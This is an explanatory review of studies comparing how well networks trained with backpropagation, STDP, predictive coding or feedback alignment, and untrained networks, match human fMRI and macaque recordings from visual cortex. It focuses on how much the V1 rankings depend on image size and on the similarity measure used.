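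STDP's lead over backpropagation at V1 is statistically significant in the main analysis, but it is fragile. When Leutenegger averaged the three people's matrices before comparing them with each network, STDP scored 0.039 and backpropagation 0.034, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero. The comparison was also one of 33 that Leutenegger classed as exploratory and did not correct for multiple testing. At V2, the two rules did not differ significantly in either analysis.

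STDP's smaller drop in score during training is also weaker evidence in its favor than it seems, because the STDP network started with a lower score. Adding the drop of 0.018 to the final score of 0.027 gives a starting score of about 0.045, compared with 0.053 for backpropagation. The STDP network's initial random weights were about 2.4 times as large, which may explain the difference. The lower start accounts for about two-thirds of STDP's advantage in the size of the drop.

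The rules' V1 scores do not follow how local the rules are. Predictive coding and STDP are both local, but one scores higher than backpropagation and the other lower. Both should score higher if local learning protected V1-like structure. Feedback alignment, which sends an error down from the output, scores lowest.

In LOC, backpropagation, predictive coding and STDP all scored higher than the untrained network, and the result for feedback alignment was borderline. The trained networks did not differ significantly from one another. In IT, Leutenegger could not distinguish the five networks from one another. Because the data are so noisy, failing to find a difference between networks does not show that they are equally similar to the brain.

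The statistical intervals reflect variation between photographs, not between people. One of the three people had a consistently weak signal, so the main findings depend on the other two.

None of the networks learned the oriented receptive fields typical of V1 cells. Their first-layer filters look like patches of opposing colours. Leutenegger measured how strongly each filter favoured one spatial frequency, as a striped filter would. The average score was 1.99 for backpropagation, 1.79 for STDP, and 1.73 for both predictive coding and the untrained network, with standard deviations of 0.45 to 0.52. The filters cover only 3 × 3 pixels, which leaves little room for stripes. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a network with V1-like receptive fields would be more similar to V1.

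### Recordings from macaques

Leutenegger (2026), in *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings*, compared the same networks with recordings from single neurons in macaques, 102 in V1 and 103 in V2, as the animals viewed 135 images of textures. The paper's original version ranked STDP and predictive coding highest in both areas, but it contained the same batch-normalisation error.

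The August correction recalculated the scores for one seed:

| Network | Macaque V1 | Macaque V2 |
|---|---|---|
| STDP | 0.266 | 0.211 |
| Untrained | 0.178 | 0.152 |
| Predictive coding | 0.178 | 0.165 |
| Feedback alignment | 0.158 | 0.177 |
| Backpropagation | 0.156 | 0.196 |

The repair lowered STDP's V1 score from 0.305 to 0.266, which is still clearly the highest. This is the strongest result for a local rule in Leutenegger's work. Predictive coding's V1 score fell from 0.210 to 0.178, level with the untrained network's. Predictive coding still scores slightly higher than backpropagation in V1 but lower in V2.

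The scores are much higher than in humans, probably because electrodes beside individual neurons record a cleaner signal than fMRI. They come from a single seed, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs, and the correction did not repeat the original five-seed analysis. The STDP network also started with larger weights than the untrained network, which could explain part of its lead.

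Leutenegger (2026), in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, reports that the differences between learning rules in how well their networks match macaque V1 and V2 shrink as the test images get closer in size to the training images.

In IT, the choice of learning rule seemed to matter less than the network's size and training data. ResNet-50, a much larger network trained with backpropagation on ImageNet, scored about 0.25, while the small networks scored between 0.07 and 0.15 after the repair. ResNet-50 had no such advantage in V1 and V2, where it scored about 0.14 to 0.21.

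### What the local rules actually trained

Backpropagation classified CIFAR-10 images far more accurately than the other rules:

| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 75.0% |
| STDP | 57.4% |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% |
| Untrained | 10.0% |

These figures come from one seed, because Leutenegger had not saved the trained networks for the other four. They are low for CIFAR-10, partly because the networks learned from only 8,000 of its 50,000 training images.

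The two local rules are only partly responsible for their networks' accuracies. Backpropagation trained the fully connected readout layers in both networks. It also trained the normalisation parameters that rescale and shift each feature in the STDP network's convolutional layers, so local learning alone did not produce those features. To train these parameters, Leutenegger's code sent errors back through the convolutional layers and discarded the resulting changes to the convolutional weights.

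Predictive coding hardly changed its weights. For one seed, Leutenegger compared the size of the total change in each convolutional layer with the size of its starting weights:

| Convolutional layer | Backpropagation | Predictive coding |
|---|---|---|
| First | 29.4% | 2.1% |
| Second | 90.4% | 7.2% |
| Third | 119.2% | 0.0% |

The third layer of the predictive coding network was still entirely random after training, so the network's readout classified images from mostly random features.

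This also makes it hard to judge predictive coding as a learning rule from its low V1 score. Predictive coding lost more similarity to V1 than backpropagation did, even though its first-layer weights changed less than a tenth as much. Leutenegger thinks such a small change is unlikely to have caused the loss. A more plausible cause is batch normalisation's stored averages, which update during training even if the weights don't change, but Leutenegger has not tested this.

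Predictive coding can be more accurate than this result suggests. The five-layer predictive coding networks in Pinchetti and colleagues' benchmark were about as accurate as backpropagation-trained ones on CIFAR-10, but nobody has yet compared one of these stronger networks with V1 in this way.

The experiment also lacks a control with random convolutional features and a trained readout. The untrained network scored 10.0%, which is chance level, because its readout was also random. Illing and colleagues' fixed random features reached 52.0% on CIFAR-10 with a trained readout, so it is unknown how much of the 57.4% and 56.7% came from local learning.

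### A local method that improves on random weights

Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2025) found a clearer benefit from local learning in *Rapid unsupervised alignment with the natural image manifold*. They trained a deep convolutional network without labels or backpropagation. Each layer applies fixed band-pass filters, called wavelets, then mixes the results with learned weights. They set these weights to the principal components of the layer's input, one layer at a time, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs.

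The study compared this network with an untrained version, whose mixing weights were random, and with a network trained on ImageNet labels. It used an encoding model, a regression that predicts each voxel's response from a network's features, instead of RSA, and measured how well the predictions correlated with responses to new images. The recordings came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI responses to photographs, and covered the ventral visual stream, the pathway from V1 to the areas that recognise objects.

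Up to the intermediate layers, the locally trained network predicted brain responses about as well as the supervised one, and the untrained network did much worse. The locally learned features were also useful for classification. Freezing the first half of the layers after the unsupervised phase and training only the rest with labels reduced accuracy only slightly.

This shows that local learning can match supervised training in the early and middle layers, but not that it does better. The method is neither STDP nor predictive coding, and Passi and colleagues calculated the principal components directly instead of learning them with a Hebbian rule.

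The poor result for random weights is hard to compare directly with Leutenegger's V1 scores because the studies used different networks, recordings and measures. The choice of measure could account for much of the apparent disagreement, since the untrained network also scored below the backpropagation-trained one in Leutenegger's own regression analysis.

### Looking for backpropagation in brain responses

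A network can resemble V1 without learning the way the brain does. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues therefore looked for signs of the learning process itself (*Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, 2026). They reasoned that if the brain sends errors backwards as activity, the gradients that backpropagation computes should help predict brain responses. The gradients should also match those responses at later times than the network's forward activities do, and the match should appear first in the highest areas.

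The team used DINOv3, an image network that learns without labels, for the main analysis and repeated the tests across eight vision networks. They used fMRI to locate brain responses and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, to time them.

The gradients predicted brain responses and explained some variation that the forward activities did not. This extra contribution was largest in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the image appeared.

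The gradients did not match brain activity in the order expected from backpropagation. For forward activity, early layers best matched areas near V1 and later layers matched areas further away (a correlation of 0.35 between layer depth and distance from V1). For gradients, this relationship was reversed (−0.27). In the MEG data, the gradients of all layers best matched brain activity at the same time as the last layer's forward activity did, rather than in sequence from late layers to early ones.

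These results are evidence against the brain using a version of backpropagation that would produce this sequence, but other versions remain possible. The brain could have a different goal from these networks and therefore different gradients. The participants were only viewing pictures or judging whether they had seen them before, so they may have been learning too little to produce strong error signals. Raugel and colleagues mention predictive coding and Hebbian rules as possible alternatives but did not test whether either predicts the recordings better.

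## How far does the answer about V1 depend on how similarity is measured?

Whether an untrained network resembles V1 more than a backpropagation-trained one depends heavily on how similarity is measured. The untrained network scored highest in the previous section's human fMRI comparison. Its lead over backpropagation disappears with smaller test images, and backpropagation scores higher when the analysis standardises each unit's responses or uses regression. Two papers by Leutenegger, from August and November 2026, explain most of this. They provide less evidence about STDP and predictive coding, because most of the new analyses compared only backpropagation with the untrained network.

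### Smaller test images

The networks learned from 32-pixel images, but the comparison with V1 used 224-pixel photographs. A first-layer filter therefore covered about 9% of the width of a training image but only 1.3% of the width of a test photograph. In the August study, Leutenegger tested the same networks on the 720 photographs at six sizes without changing any weights. The table gives the V1 scores at the smallest and largest sizes, averaged over five seeds.

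| Network | 32 pixels | 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| Untrained | 0.045 | 0.053 |
| STDP | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Predictive coding | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| Feedback alignment | 0.015 | 0.009 |

The backpropagation score at 224 pixels differs slightly from the earlier 0.022 because the August study used separately trained copies of the networks.

The untrained network leads backpropagation by 0.030 at 224 pixels (95% interval 0.018 to 0.042), but the two are level at 32 pixels. STDP scores slightly higher than backpropagation at 224 pixels and slightly lower at 32. Predictive coding scores poorly at both sizes.

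Even the tie at 32 pixels depends on comparing V1 with each network's first layer. When Leutenegger used whichever layer matched V1 best, the untrained network scored 0.011 higher than the network trained with backpropagation at 32 pixels and 0.042 higher at 224 pixels.

Two larger networks trained on 224-pixel images, ResNet-50 and the transformer Swin-Tiny, also matched V1 better on smaller images. This suggests that the effect of image size isn't simply due to trained filters suiting only images of the size they learned from. The untrained network's lead doesn't come from the finer detail in large photographs either. It still led by 0.035 when Leutenegger removed that detail by shrinking the photographs to 32 pixels and enlarging them again.

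Image size also changes the apparent effect of training. At 224 pixels, the backpropagation network's V1 score fell from 0.053 to 0.012 during the first pass through the training data, then recovered to 0.023. At 32 pixels, the same network's score was about the same after training as before. The predictive coding network's score fell by 0.025 even at 32 pixels, so image size does not explain its decline.

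### One brightness value per image

Leutenegger also tested a model without a network. It represents each photograph by its average brightness, and the distance between two photographs is their difference in average brightness. This model scored 0.054 at V1, about the same as the untrained network's 0.053.

Brightness accounts for part of the untrained network's score. Removing the influence of brightness from both the network's distances and V1's reduced the score from 0.053 to 0.026 and the network's lead over backpropagation from 0.030 to 0.017.

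The result reflects the limits of the test more than the networks themselves. The three people's V1 distances agree with each other at only 0.051, so a brightness value captures about as much of the signal as this comparison can detect. Because such a simple model does as well as the best network, small differences between learning rules are hard to interpret.

### Why each unit's average matters

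The original analysis used correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns of activity. This distance changes if the analysis first subtracts each unit's average response over all the images. Suppose a layer has three units that respond to four images as follows:

| Image | Original responses | After subtracting each unit's average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 5, 8 | 1, 0, −1 |
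| B | 0, 5, 10 | −1, 0, 1 |
| C | 2, 3, 10 | 1, −2, 1 |
| D | 0, 7, 8 | −1, 2, −1 |

The units' averages are 1, 5 and 9, which is the main reason all four original patterns rise from the first unit to the third. Images A and B have a correlation of 1, so the distance between them is 0, and the distance between A and C is 0.08. After subtracting these averages, A and B are exact opposites with a distance of 2, while the distance between A and C is 1, so A is now closer to C than to B.

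Both versions measure something real, but only the original distances include how strongly each image drives the shared profile. The adjusted ones include only departures from it. This particular choice doesn't affect Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two patterns. It is 2.83 for A and B either way, because subtracting the same numbers from both patterns doesn't change the difference between them.

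Standardising also divides each unit's responses by their standard deviation, so that units with large fluctuations do not dominate. In Leutenegger's November reanalysis, standardising the network's units turned the untrained network's lead of 0.030 into a deficit of 0.011 (interval −0.017 to −0.005). It also removed almost all of the effect of image size, with a deficit of 0.012 at 32 pixels.

### Twenty-eight ways to compare

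Leutenegger then combined four ways of preparing the units' responses, three distance measures and three ways of preparing the voxels' responses. Only 28 of the 36 combinations are distinct, because subtracting averages does not change Euclidean distances.

| Result at V1 | Number of analyses |
|---|---|
| Untrained network ahead | 5 |
| Backpropagation ahead | 9 |
| Interval includes zero | 14 |

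The five analyses that favour the untrained network are the original one and four that use Euclidean distance. All 28 analyses use the same photographs, people and networks, so their results are closely related, and some combinations may suit the question better than others. The counts therefore cannot settle which ranking is right, but they do show that the original ranking was one of several that a researcher could have reported from the same data.

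The result varies less in LOC, the object-responsive area, than in V1. Backpropagation scored higher than the untrained network in all 36 combinations, and the interval excluded zero in 20 of them.

### Predicting voxels with ridge regression

Leutenegger's regression analysis used ridge regression, which predicts each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the network's features plus a constant called the intercept. It chooses the weights w that minimise

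Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − w · xᵢ)² + α‖w‖²

where yᵢ is the voxel's response to image i, xᵢ is the list of features for that image and b is the intercept. The penalty α keeps the weights small, which matters when there are many features and few images. With a single feature that takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and responses of −2, 0 and 2, the best weight is 2 without a penalty and 1 with α = 2.

The shared profile that affects correlation distance has no effect here, because it adds the same constant to a voxel's response to every image and the intercept absorbs that constant.

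Leutenegger fitted the weights on seven-eighths of the photographs, predicted the responses to the rest, and repeated this until every photograph had been held out once. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses for the median reliable voxel, averaged over the three people. Leutenegger also varied how much spatial information the features kept. A 1 × 1 grid averages each of the first layer's 32 maps over the whole image, while an 8 × 8 grid keeps 64 regional averages per map.

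The table compares backpropagation with the untrained network and with a model that uses only brightness and local contrast. That model has two features on the 1 × 1 grid and 128 on the 8 × 8 grid.

| Grid | Features per network | Backpropagation | Backpropagation's lead over the untrained network | Brightness and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 32 | 0.064 | 0.021 | 0.081 |
| 2 × 2 | 128 | 0.070 | 0.035 | 0.087 |
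| 4 × 4 | 512 | 0.086 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| 8 × 8 | 2,048 | 0.088 | 0.045 | 0.111 |

Backpropagation beat the untrained network on every grid and in all five training runs. It also beat STDP, predictive coding and feedback alignment on every grid, by at least 0.018. Backpropagation was already ahead on the 1 × 1 grid, which discards as much spatial information as the original analysis did, so the ranking does not result from keeping that information.

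Leutenegger wrote the plan for this analysis before running it, which makes it harder to choose a method based on the result it gave. But some results for all three people were already known when the plan was written, and one person's scores were close to zero. The planned statistical test could detect only an advantage for the untrained network, so backpropagation's consistent lead was observed but not formally tested.

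The brightness-and-contrast model beat every network on every grid, and adding a network's features to it lowered its scores. The networks may still contain further information about V1, because the single penalty applied to both sets of features may have suited neither. A version with separate penalties failed its reliability check, so Leutenegger did not interpret it.

### Eight more people

The Natural Scenes Dataset is a stronger test because it has more people and a clearer signal. Leutenegger used 515 photographs that all eight participants had seen three times each. The correlation between one person's V1 distances and the average of the others' is 0.516, about ten times the figure in the original data.

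Under the dataset's standard preparation, the untrained network had no advantage in any of the 28 analyses. Backpropagation was ahead in 13, and the interval for the difference included zero in the other 15. In the analysis where the untrained network had originally led, it now trailed in all eight people, by 0.017 on average. Image size made little difference; the deficit was 0.021 at 32 pixels.

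Ridge regression gave the same result, with the untrained network scoring lower than backpropagation for every person and on each of the three grids tested. On the 4 × 4 grid, the average scores were 0.342 for the untrained network, 0.395 for backpropagation and 0.417 for brightness and contrast.

Backpropagation's advantage is therefore more consistent in the better data, but neither network models V1 well by the original measure. Both reached only 10 to 15% of the agreement between people in the similarity analysis.

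### The source of the untrained network's lead

Voxel responses also share a profile, because some voxels respond more strongly than others to almost any photograph. The usual way to remove such differences is to standardise each voxel's responses. Leutenegger originally standardised them over all of a person's scanning sessions. But each person saw the 720 test photographs in a single session, so that session's average pattern remained in every response to those photographs.

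The table shows the untrained network's lead over backpropagation for three ways of treating the voxels. Negative values favour backpropagation. The middle column uses a separate set of 100 photographs from the original dataset, which participants saw in 12 sessions. The middle and last columns both use single presentations of each photograph.

| Voxel responses | 720 photographs | 100 repeated photographs | Natural Scenes Dataset |
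|---|---|---|---|
| Not standardised | +0.100 | +0.078 | +0.116 |
| Standardised over all sessions | +0.030 | 0.000 | −0.012 |
| Standardised within each session | +0.005 | −0.007 | −0.012 |

The large value for the Natural Scenes Dataset is the best evidence for this explanation. Before downloading the unstandardised responses, Leutenegger recorded a prediction that the untrained network would lead there if the shared profile was not removed. It did so in all eight people, and only with the original combination of correlation distance and unadjusted network units. With the same voxel responses, 10 of the other analyses favoured backpropagation and 17 were unclear.

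When a shared profile remains, the distance between two photographs depends largely on how strongly each one activates it. In V1, this strength is related to the photograph's contrast. The untrained network's distances depend on its overall response strength in the same way, and much more so than the backpropagation network's. Its resemblance to V1 therefore comes from this shared dependence on response strength. The untrained network was hardly better than the backpropagation network at matching which photographs activate V1 strongly, with correlations of 0.189 and 0.187. Removing the dependence on response strength from both sets of distances changed the untrained network's lead of 0.116 over backpropagation to a deficit of 0.009.

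Some of the original result is still unexplained. With Euclidean distance, the untrained network leads by 0.023 on the 720 photographs under all three treatments, but not in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Of the 88 predictions that Leutenegger recorded in advance, 24 failed, including several about the cause. Many of the successful predictions were made after earlier results were known, so they provide weaker support than the prediction about the second dataset.

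### Other work on untrained networks

Other researchers have also found that untrained networks can do well, but for different brain areas and measures. Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled*, used representational similarity to compare versions of AlexNet with human brain activity, and found that an untrained version matched IT better than the usual trained one. Leutenegger cites this work as evidence about V1, but its main finding concerns IT, where training seems more likely to help.

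In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025), Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner greatly increased the number of random features in the last layer of three types of untrained network, as ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* describes. They then used linear models to predict responses in macaque V4 and IT, two higher visual areas, and in early to high-level human visual cortex. The extra features helped some types more than others, and the convolutional networks aligned surprisingly well with the brain. Architecture can therefore provide much brain-like structure before any learning.

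The most detailed evidence on V1 is in Farahat's 2025 doctoral thesis, *On the predictive and explanative roles of deep neural networks in neuroscience*. Farahat wrote the relevant study with Martin Vinck, although the reference list of Leutenegger's August paper credits it to Truzzi and Cusack. The study used a linear readout from VGG16, a convolutional network that was either untrained or trained on ImageNet, to predict responses recorded from macaque neurons and responses in the Natural Scenes Dataset.

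| Brain area | Difference in prediction score between trained and untrained VGG16 |
|---|---|
| Macaque V1 | 0.009 |
| Human V1, ventral part | 0.008 |
| Human V1, dorsal part | 0.012 |
| Macaque IT | 0.132 |
| Human VO1 | 0.138 |
| Human VO2 | 0.176 |

Training made a large difference in the higher visual areas VO1 and VO2 and in IT, but hardly any in V1. As in Leutenegger's August study, the V1 score fell after the first pass through the training data and recovered later.

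Farahat and Vinck then built smaller networks to test which parts of the architecture matter. Among the untrained ones, those with rectified linear units predicted V1 best. The researchers also measured the complexity of the function each network computes, where a straight line is simple and a curve with many bends is complex. Complexity accounted for 81 to 86% of the variation in V1 scores but only 55 to 63% in higher areas. Random weights may therefore be enough for V1 if the network is non-linear enough, while higher areas depend more on what the weights have learned.

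The untrained networks predicted V1 responses well but lacked V1's selectivity for orientation. Training the non-linear networks on V1 responses made their units more selective and brought the distribution of selectivity closer to that of recorded macaque neurons. A network can therefore score highly on prediction even if its receptive fields are quite unlike those of V1.

This near-tie at V1 contrasts with backpropagation's clear lead in Leutenegger's ridge analysis, even though both analyses used the Natural Scenes Dataset. One likely reason is that Leutenegger used fewer features, from the 32 maps in the first layer of a small network, while VGG16 has many wide layers. A readout with more random features is more likely to find useful combinations of them.

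*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* reports that networks with random weights matched the brain better than pretrained classifiers under both kinds of measure, regression and representational similarity analysis. But an evolutionary search had selected their architectures to match the brain, so brain data shaped these networks despite their random weights. *How well do deep neural networks trained on object recognition* found that networks with random weights predicted visual responses in mice as well as trained networks did, but noted that primates may differ.

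### What remains for STDP and predictive coding

STDP's narrow lead over backpropagation in human V1 is now doubtful. It appears at 224 pixels but not at 32, and it reverses under ridge regression. It also comes from the same combination of correlation distance, unadjusted units and voxel preparation that produced the untrained network's lead. Leutenegger has not reported whether the lead over backpropagation remains after standardisation within each session, or whether it appears in the Natural Scenes Dataset.

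STDP's higher score in macaque V1 is a separate result from a single training run, and the November reanalysis did not test it.

In this project's human V1 comparisons, predictive coding scored below backpropagation at both image sizes and on every ridge grid. The result is consistent, but it comes from one network whose first-layer weights hardly changed during training, so it is a poor test of the learning rule.

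The ridge results also don't show that local learning in general produces worse models of early vision. Passi and colleagues found that a different, label-free local rule strongly improved a network's predictions of fMRI responses in visual cortex. A fairer test of STDP and predictive coding would use versions that train all their layers effectively and compare them with brain responses in the Natural Scenes Dataset, where higher agreement between people leaves far more room to measure differences between the rules.
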